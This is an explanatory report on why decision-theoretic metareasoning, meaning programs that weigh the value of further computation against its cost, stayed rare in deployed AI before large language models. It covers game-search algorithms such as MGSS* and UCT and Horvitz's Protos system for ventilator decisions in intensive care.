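# Why explicit metareasoning stayed rare in deployed AI systems before large language models

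## What is explicit metareasoning, and what counts as deploying it?

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. In artificial intelligence, it usually means that a program manages its own computation. While working on a problem, the program also estimates which calculation to do next and when to stop calculating and act. The subject took shape in the late 1980s, when Eric Horvitz at Stanford, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, and Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy at Brown applied decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to the choice of computations. Their programs gave encouraging results in the laboratory. But few systems in everyday use before large language models appear to have managed their computation this way, and there are conflicting explanations for why.

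Metareasoning has no agreed definition, as Cox and Raja acknowledge in *Metareasoning*, the introduction to a collection of research papers. The chapters they introduce describe systems ranging from robots that recognise themselves in a mirror to programs that diagnose their own failures. The question of why explicit metareasoning was rarely deployed concerns a narrower activity that Cox and Raja call classical metareasoning, which is deciding whether to act now or keep reasoning, given that delay has a downside.

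### Two levels, and some tools for moving between them

When someone plans a trip to run eight errands, working out a sensible order for the shops is *object-level* computation, which is aimed at the task itself. Deciding whether to keep improving the order or leave the house is *metalevel* computation, which selects object-level computations and stops them. Schut and Wooldridge's 2001 survey, *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, makes the same distinction using chess. Which opening to play is an object-level question, and whether to think about the opening at all is a metalevel one.

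In a game-playing program, the metalevel can decide which lines of play to search as well as when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) point out in *Selecting Computations* that classical programs typically explore sequences of moves in a fixed order down to a limited depth, and so waste effort on lines that are hopeless or entirely predictable. A metalevel that picked the lines most likely to affect the choice of move would produce better decisions from the same amount of search.

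Stopping early only makes sense if the unfinished work is usable. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz complained that computer science theorists measured the time an algorithm needs to finish, as though a partial answer had no value. The Saturday shopper can start with a list in any order, then try swaps and keep each one that shortens the drive. She has a usable list from the first minute, and it improves as she works.

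Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named procedures of this sort *anytime algorithms*. They return an answer whenever they are interrupted, and the quality of the answer depends on how long they have run. Dean and Boddy wanted such algorithms because many planning tasks needed answers sooner than the usual standard of efficiency in computer science, running time that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size, could ensure. They argued that a planner facing an imminent event needs the best answer it can compute in the time it has. Horvitz used the term *flexible computation* for methods whose results improve gradually, so that stopping early brings a known loss.

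After a few Saturdays, the shopper knows roughly how much time swapping saves. The first ten swaps might save half an hour and the next ten only four minutes. Writing down that expectation gives a *performance profile*, which is the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time.

A controller can use profiles to calculate how to divide computing time among algorithms. Schut and Wooldridge describe a robot courier that Boddy and Dean used as a test problem. The robot had to order its delivery stops and plan the paths between them, with an anytime algorithm for each job. The researchers gathered statistics on both algorithms beforehand, and the scheduler used them at run time to divide the computing time. In its general form, the scheduler works backwards from the last deadline. Any time after an earlier deadline goes to the tasks still open, since planning for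 a past event is useless. Before that point, each slice goes to the algorithm with the steepest profile, the one that would improve most with a little more time. Boddy and Dean proved this schedule optimal, assuming that returns diminish, that the system knows when the events will occur, and that the value of one response does not depend on the others. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveyed a wide range of ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms.

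A shopper who doesn't want to decide each time how long to plan can follow a rule instead. On a quiet day she plans for ten minutes, and if the shops close within the hour she goes without planning. This rule is a *compiled policy*. She has worked out in advance how much thinking each kind of situation deserves, so on the day she only has to recognise the situation. Horvitz included such policies in the theory from the start. He argued that under severe time pressure a stored default can be worth more than anything the system could compute, and that the choice between storing and computing depends on factors such as the cost of memory and the difficulty of the inference. The theory therefore never implied that every well-designed system should reason about its own reasoning while running, so a shortage of run-time controllers does not, on its own, refute it.

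### What one more computation is worth

The idea that reasoning uses limited resources is older than these programs. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores the resources that inference uses, from type II rationality, which takes them into account. Sources disagree about the date. Horvitz traces the distinction to Good's *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Hay and colleagues place the term after 1968, when Good proposed controlling chess search by its expected improvement.

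James Matheson reached much the same idea through decision analysis in 1968. Two years earlier, Ronald Howard had shown how to calculate the value of a piece of information before buying it. Matheson applied the method to analysis itself, and calculated what further analysis of a bidding problem, one of Howard's examples, would be worth.

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final decision from a further computation, minus the cost of doing it. Horvitz defined the same quantity in 1987 as the increase in object-level utility less the cost of the additional computing. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a paper from Stanford's Protos project, uses the name expected value of computation, or EVC. As a formula:

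value of computation = (expected value of the best action after computing) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of computing)

Suppose a system must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 0.60. Action B is worth either 0.80 with probability 0.25 or 0.40 with probability 0.75, and one more computation would determine which. The expected value of B is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, so a system that had to act immediately would choose A and get 0.60.

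If the system computes first, then three times in four it finds that B is poor, takes A anyway, and gains nothing. One time in four it finds that B is good, switches, and gains 0.20. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If the delay reduces the payoff by 0.02, the net value of computing is 0.03, so the system should compute first. If the reduction is 0.06, the net value is −0.01, so the system should act at once.

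The computation is useful only because it might change the decision. If B's good case were worth 0.58 instead of 0.80, the computation would still determine B's value exactly, but it would have no benefit because A would be chosen either way. A controller that aimed only to reduce uncertainty would wrongly treat the computation as useful.

Subtracting 0.02 from 0.05 also makes sense only if someone has already expressed the loss from delay in the same units as the action's outcome. Hay and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for every computation and acknowledge that this is a simplification. In many settings the loss from a second's delay depends on the situation, and a designer then needs a *time-dependent utility*, a measure of how the value of an action falls as it is delayed.

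The example is easy because a single computation settles everything. More often a system faces long chains of possible computations, and valuing the next one exactly would mean considering everything the system might do after each possible result. The usual shortcut is the *single-step* or *myopic* assumption, which values a computation as if the system had to act immediately after it. This undervalues computations that help only when followed by others. Suppose that learning B's worth takes two steps, that each step subtracts 0.02 from the system's utility, and that the first step alone could never change the choice. A myopic controller values the first step at −0.02 and stops, although the two steps together would add 0.05 and subtract only 0.04.

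Hay and colleagues prove the general result that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic rule recommends it. The myopic rule can therefore stop too soon, but it never continues when the optimal policy would stop. They also prove that the average number of computations under the optimal policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to know every action's true value) divided by the cost of each computation. In the two-action example, this limit is 2.5 computations at a cost of 0.02 and less than one at 0.06.

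The controller also uses resources. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, posted online in 2021, Horvitz and Breese see significant potential gains from metareasoning, but the resources it uses are no longer available for solving the problem. Deciding how long to think also raises the question of how long to take over that decision, and so on. Horvitz recognized this regress in 1987 and expected designers to stop it in many cases with limits they found by experiment or simply assumed.

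### Thinking harder and finding out more

Because Matheson borrowed his method from Howard, the same arithmetic gives the value of outside information. If the computation in the example were a blood test that cost 0.02 and would show whether treatment B suits this patient, the expected benefit would still be 0.05 and the test would be worth ordering. Hay and colleagues also draw this parallel. The evidence in classical statistics might be physical samples from a batch of products, while in the metalevel problem it is the output of simulations.

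A test gives the system a fact it did not have, while a computation only works out more of what follows from the facts and the model already in memory. A system with unlimited computing power could still benefit from ordering blood tests, but it would not need a controller to ration its computation. The *value of information* is therefore part of ordinary decision theory, and a program can calculate it without metareasoning.

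Horvitz drew the contrast in two diagrams. He began with a *belief network*, a graph of uncertain propositions and their probabilistic dependencies, and added actions and values to represent a medical diagnosis problem. The decisions in this network are which diagnosis to adopt and whether to run a test. He then attached a separate control network, which contains decisions about the computation and represents delay, deadlines and how clear the result is to the user. A system with only the diagnosis network may give a doctor excellent advice about tests while running the same inference procedure to the end for every patient.

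To count as metareasoning, a system has to weigh its own processing, not just the delay in getting information from outside. MYCIN, an early expert system that advised on infectious diseases, could not reach a decision until a 48-hour laboratory identification was complete, according to Schut and Wooldridge, although a physician would often have to act on early signs of bacterial growth. If MYCIN had weighed the laboratory's delay against the benefit of the result, it would have been calculating the value of information, which is not enough on its own to be metareasoning. Many systems that reached users calculated only the value of outside information, and counting them as metareasoners would make the technique seem far more common than it was.

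### A test for deployment

A system counts as a deployed explicit metareasoning controller if it meets four conditions.

1. While running, it estimates how much further computation would improve the answer or decision at hand.
2. It weighs that benefit against the cost of computing, in the same units.
3. The outcome of the comparison changes what the system computes next, or when it stops.
4. People outside the project that built the system use it for real work.

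These conditions exclude a fair amount of software that clearly has a metalevel. TEIRESIAS, built on top of a MYCIN-type system, rated the applicable rules and chose which to run. But the ratings only ranked rules against each other, as Schut and Wooldridge explain, and did not describe what running a rule would achieve, so TEIRESIAS could not weigh a rule's benefit against the computation it would require. SOAR, a general problem-solving architecture, could simulate computation steps before choosing among them, but its model of those steps had no way to trade time for accuracy.

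Go programs are harder to classify. The UCT rule, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, uses the results so far to choose which simulated game to run next. Hay and colleagues object that the rule comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which every trial is a real action with a real payoff, and that it includes no way to decide when to stop. UCT adapts as it runs, but it does not weigh the benefit of another simulation against the computing time it would take.

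A demonstration on archived cases does not meet the condition about use, and neither does a trial that the developers run for themselves, however good the results.

Systems without an explicit controller still have to stop somehow, and the alternatives differ in how much of the value calculation they retain.

| Arrangement | What sets the amount of computation | When anyone weighs benefit against cost | Grade |
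|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit controller | The running system's own estimate | At run time, for the case at hand | Full |
| Compiled policy | A rule that varies with the type of case | Beforehand, in design or tuning | Partial |
| Fixed limit | A constant, such as ten seconds or eight moves ahead | Beforehand, if at all | Weak |
| User decides | A person who presses stop or picks a setting | At the time, in the person's head | None |

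The line between an explicit controller and a compiled policy is hard to draw. Boddy and Dean's courier robot relied on statistics from earlier runs, yet it meets every condition except real use. Its scheduler combined those statistics at run time with the deadlines it faced, and it could weigh thinking against delivering because both were measured in time. If the researchers had computed the best division of time in advance and stored the answers in a table, the robot might have behaved identically but earned only a partial grade. The grade depends on whether the calculation happens at run time or in advance, not on the system's quality. A compiled policy can outperform an explicit controller because it uses almost no run time deciding how much to think.

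This report covers the period from 1987, the year of Horvitz's paper, to the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and large language models reached a mass public. The published record for those years has a bias that nobody can fully correct, because academics write up controllers that never leave the laboratory, while a trading firm or defence contractor with a working one has little reason to describe it. Proprietary systems may well be missing, so "rare" can only mean rare among systems whose inner workings someone has described publicly.

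## What did Russell and Wefald build, and how well did it work?

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wrote an Othello program that had no fixed search depth. Before each step, its algorithm, MGSS\*, estimated the value of examining one more position, and when nothing was worth the time, the program made its move. Russell and Wefald (1989) reported in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that MGSS\* soundly beat a conventional search while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both programs scored positions the same way.

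The conventional search was alpha-beta, the standard method in game programs of the time. Such a program builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each *node* is the resulting position. An evaluation function scores the positions at the tips of the tree, the *leaves*. The program then works back towards the root, taking the highest score among the available moves where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. Alpha-beta saves work by skipping a branch once it can show that the branch won't affect the result, but it still examines every other branch down to the depth the programmer chose.

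### Pricing one step of search

MGSS\* grows its tree a little at a time.

1. For each leaf, it estimates how *expanding* the leaf, which means generating the positions one move further on, might change the value of the top-level move that leads there.
2. It turns this estimate into an expected benefit and subtracts the cost of the time.
3. It expands the leaf with the highest net value and updates the tree.
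4. When no leaf has a positive net value, it plays the move that now looks best.

Suppose that move A currently looks best, with value α, and that the leaf lies somewhere below a rival move B. Expanding the leaf will give B some new value x, and the program has a probability density p(x) for where x will land. The benefit is then

expected benefit = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken from x = α upwards.

The integral starts at α because if B ends up below that point, the program plays A anyway and gains nothing. If B ends up above α, the program switches to B and gains the difference.

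Suppose move A is worth 10 discs and move B is worth 8, and that expanding a leaf below B would leave B anywhere between 4 and 12 with equal probability. B overtakes A one time in four, by 1 disc on average, so the expected benefit is 0.25 discs. If the time is worth 0.1 discs, the program should expand the leaf. If the expansion could only leave B between 6 and 10, the benefit would be zero. Expanding a leaf below A helps when it shows that A is worse than B.

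Russell and Wefald got the probabilities from statistics on Othello positions. They assumed that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, whatever move it leads to. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of the theory chapter in Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, describes this model. The simplification is reasonable for a board game, where time spent on one move is no longer available for the others.

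### Why many leaves are worth nothing

Calculating an integral for every leaf would be slow, so Russell and Wefald looked for leaves that the program could rule out without calculating one. Suppose move A is worth 10 to the program, and the opponent has three replies to move B, worth 8, 9 and 13 to the program. B is worth 8, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Expanding the reply worth 9 or the one worth 13 cannot raise B, since the opponent could still choose the 8. Expanding the reply worth 8 could raise B only as far as 9, because the opponent would then choose the reply worth 9. B would still be worth less than A, so none of the three expansions can change the program's move, and none has any value, however uncertain the scores are.

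A later paper by Russell turns this reasoning into four tests for a node below a rival move. First, the node's parent must be able to affect the choice of move. Second, if it is the program's turn at the node, the node must be the lowest-valued reply found so far, as the 8 is here. Third, if it is the opponent's turn, the node's value must be able to rise above those of the alternatives the program already has higher in the tree. Fourth, an unlimited rise in the node's value must be enough to lift the top-level move above α. The third reply fails the second test, and the first reply fails the fourth.

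Alpha-beta prunes on similar grounds, but MGSS\* also ranks the remaining leaves, so it can search one line deeply and barely search another.

### The Othello results

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from about 1990 that went online much later, introduced an improved program, MGSS2. MGSS\* had to generate all the successors of a leaf at once, so it wasted effort on positions it could have judged from only a few. MGSS2 generates successors one at a time and can stop at any point.

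To do this, it needs a value for a position that it has only partly examined. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, and their values follow a standard bell curve. The program has evaluated six, and the lowest is −1.7. Each of the other four has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being lower, so the chance that at least one is lower is roughly one in six. The average value of the position is therefore slightly less than −1.7. MGSS2 calculates this average and passes it up the tree instead of the plain minimum.

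Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta from random starting positions, with the two programs taking turns as black. Both used a slightly improved version of the evaluation function from BILL, a strong Othello program.

| Alpha-beta's depth | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 | about 5 to 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 | about 61 to 1 |

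Russell had adjusted the cost of time until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent, so the main result is the node count. The wins show only that the adjustment worked, and eight games are weak evidence even for that, because a given side would score 6–2 or better about 14 per cent of the time if the two players were equally good. The node counts are more reliable, because eight games of Othello include a couple of hundred decisions for each player and a gap of 61 to 1 is very unlikely to be luck. Russell called the results preliminary and expected bigger savings in Go, where each position offers many more moves.

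But tournament games are timed, so the time spent on each node also matters. To match alpha-beta's speed, MGSS2 could take at most about 5 times as long per node at depth 2 and about 61 times as long at depth 6. Alpha-beta does very little work at each node, whereas MGSS2 has to maintain bounds and estimate integrals. Russell admitted that the full expression for the value of a computation was not easy to evaluate while the program was running, so he tabulated what he could in advance and approximated the rest.

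It is unclear whether anyone published running times for either program. Russell's results give only node counts. The abstract of the 1989 paper describes MGSS\* as a low-overhead algorithm, but Frank (1994), in his MIT master's thesis *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, wrote that its running time grew faster than the size of the tree it built, so it was not really competitive with alpha-beta on time. Frank based this on the algorithm's rate of growth rather than on measured times, and he was writing about MGSS\*, so his argument does not settle the matter for MGSS2. It does suggest that the advantage in nodes would shrink in longer searches, the ones that matter in serious play.

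The approach also took a lot of mathematical work for each new problem. Russell found the derivation for Othello strenuous at times, and warned that designers of complex real-world systems could not expect such neat formulas. He suggested that programs could instead learn the value of each kind of computation by recording how much it had improved past decisions. He and Wefald had made an early attempt at this in 1989.

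### The same idea without an opponent

Russell and Wefald also applied their method to route-finding and puzzles, where a program searches for the shortest path to a goal. *Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999), which summarizes another chapter of the 1991 book, describes the resulting algorithm, DTA\*. Earlier real-time methods, such as Korf's RTA\*, looked ahead to a preset depth before each move. DTA\* has no depth limit and stops looking ahead when no further expansion is worth the time it would take.

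Suppose DTA\* estimates a total cost of 20 for the best first step and 23 for the next best. These estimates are lower bounds that can only rise as the search goes deeper, so searching below the second option won't make it look any better. The program will switch only if every leaf below the leading option rises above 23. It therefore starts with the leaf least likely to do so, usually the one with the lowest estimate. If that leaf stays low, the program keeps the leading option after as little search as possible.

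Russell and Wefald compared DTA\* with a fixed-depth method on robot path-planning and on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Prasangsit reports no scores, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

### Stopping too soon

MGSS\* relied on the single-step assumption, valuing each expansion as if it were the last before the move. This can make the program stop searching too early. Expanding any one of the three replies to move B could not raise B's value above 10, so MGSS\* values each expansion at zero and stops. But if the program expanded both the reply worth 8 and the reply worth 9, and both rose to 12, B would be worth 12 and the program should play it.

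Russell and Wefald themselves called the assumption "untenable in general" in their 1989 abstract. Frank considered it a more fundamental problem than the approximations in the program's statistics, because MGSS\* could not keep searching once no single leaf might change its choice of move. Such a program can't make use of a long time limit. With three minutes to think, an alpha-beta opponent can look a few moves further ahead, while MGSS\* may have no search left that it rates as worthwhile.

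Hay and colleagues proved that a myopic controller never computes when the optimal policy would stop. They also measured how badly it errs by stopping too early. They gave several controllers a choice among 25 actions, each with an unknown chance of success. Before choosing, a controller could simulate any action as often as it liked, with a fixed penalty for each simulation. As the penalty shrank, the other controllers tended to keep improving, but the myopic controller levelled off because it quickly reached a position in which no single simulation could change its choice.

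This happens after very little evidence. Suppose one action has succeeded in 7 of 10 simulations and another in 5 of 10. If every success rate was equally likely at the outset, the estimated chances of success are 8/12, or 0.67, and 6/12, or 0.50. One more success for the weaker action would raise its estimate to 0.54, and one more failure for the stronger action would lower its estimate to 0.62. Neither result would change the ranking, so the myopic controller stops, even if another thousand simulations would take almost no computing time.

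Hay and colleagues proposed a better approximation, the *blinkered* policy, which considers any number of further simulations but only of one action at a time. In the test with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed every other method they tried. It also takes more computing, and they recommended it mainly where each simulation itself needs a lot of computing or the decision is critical.

Eric Baum and Warren Smith, two researchers at NEC, had already dropped the single-step assumption in a game-playing program. They estimated how much a leaf would matter given the further search likely to follow, rather than assuming the program would move right after expanding it. To limit running time, they expanded a fixed fraction of the leaves at once before revaluing the tree, because revaluing it after every expansion would make the total work grow as the square of the tree's size. In *Rational partial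 state-graph search*, a survey of such methods, Frank judged that their approach kept the advantages of MGSS\* and had none of its main faults. By the mid-1990s, researchers had plausible remedies for both of the faults that Frank thought most serious. If those faults were the only obstacle, later game programs should have adopted the repaired version.

### Go and the slot machines

From 2006, the strongest Go programs instead judged a move by playing many randomised games from it to the end and counting the wins. Under the UCT rule, a program choosing the next game to simulate favours moves with good results so far but occasionally tries neglected ones.

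UCT and Russell and Wefald's method both decide where to spend the next bit of computation, but Hay and colleagues argue that UCT addresses a different problem because it treats simulations like real bets. A gambler choosing among slot machines has good reason to avoid one that seems poor, whereas a program that simulates a poor move loses only the time the simulation takes. The program should therefore return to an unpromising move if the result might change its decision, and rules from bandit theory, such as UCT, do this too rarely.

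One of their examples shows that the difference involves more than the amount of exploration. Action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. A third action has a known value. The program can learn the true value of either uncertain action at a loss of 0.2.

- If the third action is worth 0, action 2 is the favourite with an average of 1. Learning action 1's value offers an immediate expected gain of 0.25, because half the time the program would switch and gain 0.5. Learning action 2's value gains nothing by itself, because even at 0.25 action 2 is still the best choice. The program should look at action 1 first.
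- If the third action is worth 1, the program has a safe alternative to action 2. Learning action 2's value now offers a gain of 0.375, which beats the 0.25 from action 1, and the program should look at action 2 first.

In the classic bandit problem, the best strategy is to score each machine on its own record alone and pull the one with the highest score. No such rule can reproduce this reversal, because nothing about actions 1 and 2 has changed.

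Hay and colleagues then tried their ideas in Go. They modified Pachi, a leading open-source program, so that it chose which top-level move to simulate by estimating the value of the information. They had no reliable starting probabilities for Go moves, so they used an upper limit on how much more simulation could help. For a rival move that has already had n simulations, the limit on the benefit per further simulation is

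2 × (1 − leader's win rate) / n × exp(−1.37 × gap² × n),

where the gap is the difference between the two win rates. If the leader wins 55 per cent of its simulated games and the rival 45 per cent, the limit is about 0.00005 after 300 simulations of the rival and about a billionth after 1,000. The program stopped and played once the limit for every move fell below a set cost, and it saved its unused simulations for later moves.

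They played 1,000 games in each condition on a small 9×9 board, against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine. With the stopping threshold at one millionth, the modified program almost always did better than UCT. It won 64 per cent of games when each side had a nominal 10,000 simulations per move, far more than chance would explain. The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher budgets, because stopping early leads to badly chosen moves when simulations are scarce, and the simulations saved add little to later moves when they are plentiful.

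That score came from a narrow test. The UCT engine was strong but not the strongest in Pachi. Hay and colleagues chose it because the better engines had extra features that would have obscured the effect they wanted to study. Their program calculated the benefit of a simulation, but its cost was a threshold they set by trying several values and seeing which one won. In principle, the cost should be what the simulation would be worth later in the game, but they doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately. They also controlled only the choice among top-level moves. Deeper in the tree, where a simulation serves to improve the estimate of a position, they had nothing better to propose than UCT.

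### What the leading programs used

No leading Othello, chess or Go program is publicly known to have adopted Russell and Wefald's method of controlling search. The Othello program Logistello would have been a natural candidate. Michael Buro, who wrote it, reports that it dominated computer Othello for several years and beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* describes ProbCut as one of Logistello's main improvements. ProbCut uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one, and skips the deep search if it is sufficiently unlikely to matter. The programmer sets the required level of confidence in advance. Like MGSS\*, ProbCut uses statistics to find irrelevant lines, but it never compares the benefit of searching a line with the time it would take.

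Frank wrote in 1994 that the dominant selective method in chess was singular extensions, which the Deep Thought team had developed. A program using this method searches further along a line when one move stands out as much better than the alternatives. Frank observed that special-case methods like this had been more popular and more successful in competition than general ones. He expected general methods to catch on once researchers worked on a wider variety of games, because nobody would have to reinvent them for each game. Go programs did eventually adopt a general method, but it was UCT rather than Russell and Wefald's.

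The developers of these programs say little about why they passed over decision-theoretic control, and it is unclear how many of them tried it. Alpha-beta's strength is probably part of the reason. *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* (Baum and Smith, 1997) argues for an alternative but acknowledges alpha-beta's great computational efficiency and its success in many games. By 2001, programs had surpassed the best human players at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) attributes the progress to better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and much faster hardware. Programmers who wanted to win had other ways to improve, and searching fewer nodes didn't help if the bookkeeping used up the time saved.

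There could be exceptions that nobody wrote about. The web guide *the strong learning othello programs* notes that most Othello programmers neither write papers nor release their source code.

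## How did Horvitz's flexible computation handle medical emergencies?

Eric Horvitz built Protos at Stanford in the late 1980s to deal with problems like medical emergencies, where the harm from each second of delay depends on what is wrong with the patient. Protos had to weigh that harm before the diagnosis was known, whereas an Othello program can treat every second as equally harmful. It calculated the probability of a dangerous condition in small steps, and before each step it estimated whether the extra precision was worth the delay in treatment.

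The main example in Horvitz's doctoral dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), is a 79-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in stable distress or on the way to respiratory failure. Protos has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Without one, a patient in respiratory failure runs a high risk of cardiac arrest. But her airway could become blocked while the tube goes in, and it might take a long time to wean her off the ventilator, with a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia in the meantime.

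### The treatment threshold

There are four possible outcomes, and Horvitz gave each a utility between 0 and 1.

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Do not ventilate | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ventilating a patient in respiratory failure gains 0.35, and ventilating one who isn't loses 0.30. If the probability of failure is p, ventilation is the better choice when 0.35 × p is greater than 0.30 × (1 − p), which is when p is above a *treatment threshold* of about 0.46. Protos only needs to determine whether p is above or below that threshold.

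The threshold rises while the program calculates. Ventilation helps less the longer a patient has been in respiratory failure, and Horvitz assumed that its value would eventually fall from 0.40 to 0.05, the same as doing nothing. Once it has fallen to 0.20, ventilation gains only 0.15 for a patient in failure but still loses 0.30 for a patient who isn't, so the threshold is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or about 0.67. A patient with a 60 per cent chance of failure should have been ventilated at the start, but under these assumptions the benefit no longer justifies the risk.

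### Putting a price on a second

Horvitz put the harm from delay on the same scale as the four outcomes using a method from his principal adviser, Ronald Howard, the decision analyst who developed the concept of the value of information. The method involves asking people what risk of death they would accept to escape their situation.

Suppose you are in respiratory failure and will go on a ventilator in one minute. You could instead take a treatment that will instantly either cure you or kill you painlessly. If you would accept up to a 60 per cent chance of death, your present situation has a utility of 0.40. If the ventilator were two minutes away, you might accept up to a 62 per cent chance. The extra minute then lowers the utility by 0.02.

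Howard's unit for small risks is the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. The extra minute therefore adds 20,000 micromorts, or about 333 a second. Horvitz found it useful to ask for the risk added by delay directly in micromorts per second. Howard had also provided a way to convert small risks into dollars, although in his model some risks are so large that no sum would persuade someone to take them.

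Protos stored the answers as straight lines or exponential curves. On an exponential curve, a *decay constant* sets how fast the value of a treatment falls. A treatment loses half its value in about eleven and a half minutes if the constant is 0.001 per second, and in under 90 seconds if it is 0.008.

The answers came from a physician, Geoffrey Rutledge, rather than from patients. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) identifies him as the source of the emergency-medicine expertise. He also specified functions that adjusted the estimated loss from delay to a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. When vital signs were unavailable, Protos used a stored default for that type of case. Horvitz acknowledged that patients' preferences might differ from these estimates, but pointed out that doctors also usually have to guess what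 their patients would want.

### Bounds that tighten

The probability of respiratory failure came from ALARM, a 37-node belief network for intensive care. Some nodes in ALARM are connected by more than one path. These loops make exact calculation difficult because the same evidence can reach a node by several routes, and the program must avoid counting it twice.

Judea Pearl had found a way to break the loops, called *conditioning*. The program picks a few nodes that together cut every loop, and assumes a value for each. This leaves a network without loops, which is easy to solve. The program does this for every combination of assumed values and averages the answers, weighting each by how likely its combination is. In ALARM, one choice of five nodes gave 144 subproblems, one for each combination.

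Pearl's method gives no answer until it has solved every combination. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), a 1989 conference paper that went online much later, turned it into a method that can stop at any point. The program solves the likeliest combinations first and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the final answer.

Suppose the most likely combination has a probability of 0.50, and in that case the patient has a 0.30 chance of respiratory failure. This contributes 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 to the answer. The unsolved combinations have a total probability of 0.50, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.50, which puts the final answer between 0.15 and 0.65. The next two steps narrow this range.

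| Combination | Its probability | Chance of failure under it | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

After three subproblems, the upper bound is below the threshold of 0.46. If the threshold only rises from here, solving the other 141 subproblems cannot change the recommendation, which is to keep the patient off the ventilator.

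The gap between the bounds always equals the total probability of the unsolved combinations. Protos calculated these probabilities before it solved any subproblems, so it could predict exactly how much the next step would narrow the gap, but not where in the old range the new one would fall. Bounded conditioning provides a performance profile for the case at hand, while most anytime algorithms have only a profile averaged over past runs.

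*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* reports how fast the bounds tightened on a computer with a 17 MHz Motorola processor. Each subproblem took 12 seconds. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds and six subproblems it was a quarter of its original size. Solving all 144 subproblems would have taken nearly half an hour.

The fast start depends on a few combinations being much more likely than the rest. Horvitz worked through a hypothetical network with 14 loop-cutting nodes, each with two possible values, one 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent. That makes 16,384 subproblems, but solving fewer than 200 of them halves the gap. If all the combinations were equally likely, halving the gap would require solving 8,192.

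### Whether to solve one more

Protos began with a quick check. Using the average speed at which the bounds had tightened in earlier cases, it estimated whether any calculation was worthwhile, and if not it recommended an action at once. Otherwise it went into a loop:

1. Estimate the value of solving one more subproblem, allowing for the delay.
2. If the value is positive, solve the subproblem and update the bounds.
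3. If the value is zero or negative, stop and recommend the action that now looks best.

To make the estimate, Protos treated every probability between the bounds as equally likely and based its action on the midpoint. Suppose the bounds on respiratory failure are 0.25 and 0.75. The midpoint is 0.50, so for now Protos would recommend ventilation. The next subproblem has a probability of 0.20 and takes 12 seconds to solve. Solving it will narrow the gap between the bounds from 0.50 to 0.30, so the new midpoint will fall between 0.40 and 0.60. If the new midpoint is below the threshold, Protos will change its recommendation and spare the patient ventilation that probably wasn't needed.

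With Horvitz's four utilities and a decay constant of 0.001, the chance of making that change adds about 0.007 to expected utility, while the delay subtracts about 0.002, so Protos should solve the subproblem. If the constant is 0.008, the delay subtracts about 0.018. The chance of making the change adds more too, about 0.012, because the threshold will rise to 0.49 during the 12 seconds, which makes a midpoint below it more likely. But the loss is still larger than the gain, so Protos should stop and recommend ventilation.

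Horvitz reduced this calculation to a short formula, which made each estimate far quicker than solving a subproblem. Protos counted the time spent on each estimate as part of the delay. The formula is approximate because Protos treated every position for the next pair of bounds as equally likely, which implies that probabilities near the middle of the current range are likelier than those at the edges, but the formula does not give them more weight. Horvitz recognised this inconsistency and argued that it mattered little when the new range was much narrower than the old one.

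### How long Protos took

Horvitz and Rutledge ran two versions of a ventilator case on ALARM. The patient had either a life-threatening respiratory condition or a minor reaction that would usually clear up with little treatment. In the urgent version, where ventilation quickly lost its value, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. They then ran the full calculation, which supported the same choice. In the milder version, Protos made the same recommendation after 40 seconds, when the upper bound had fallen below the threshold and no further calculation could have changed the result.

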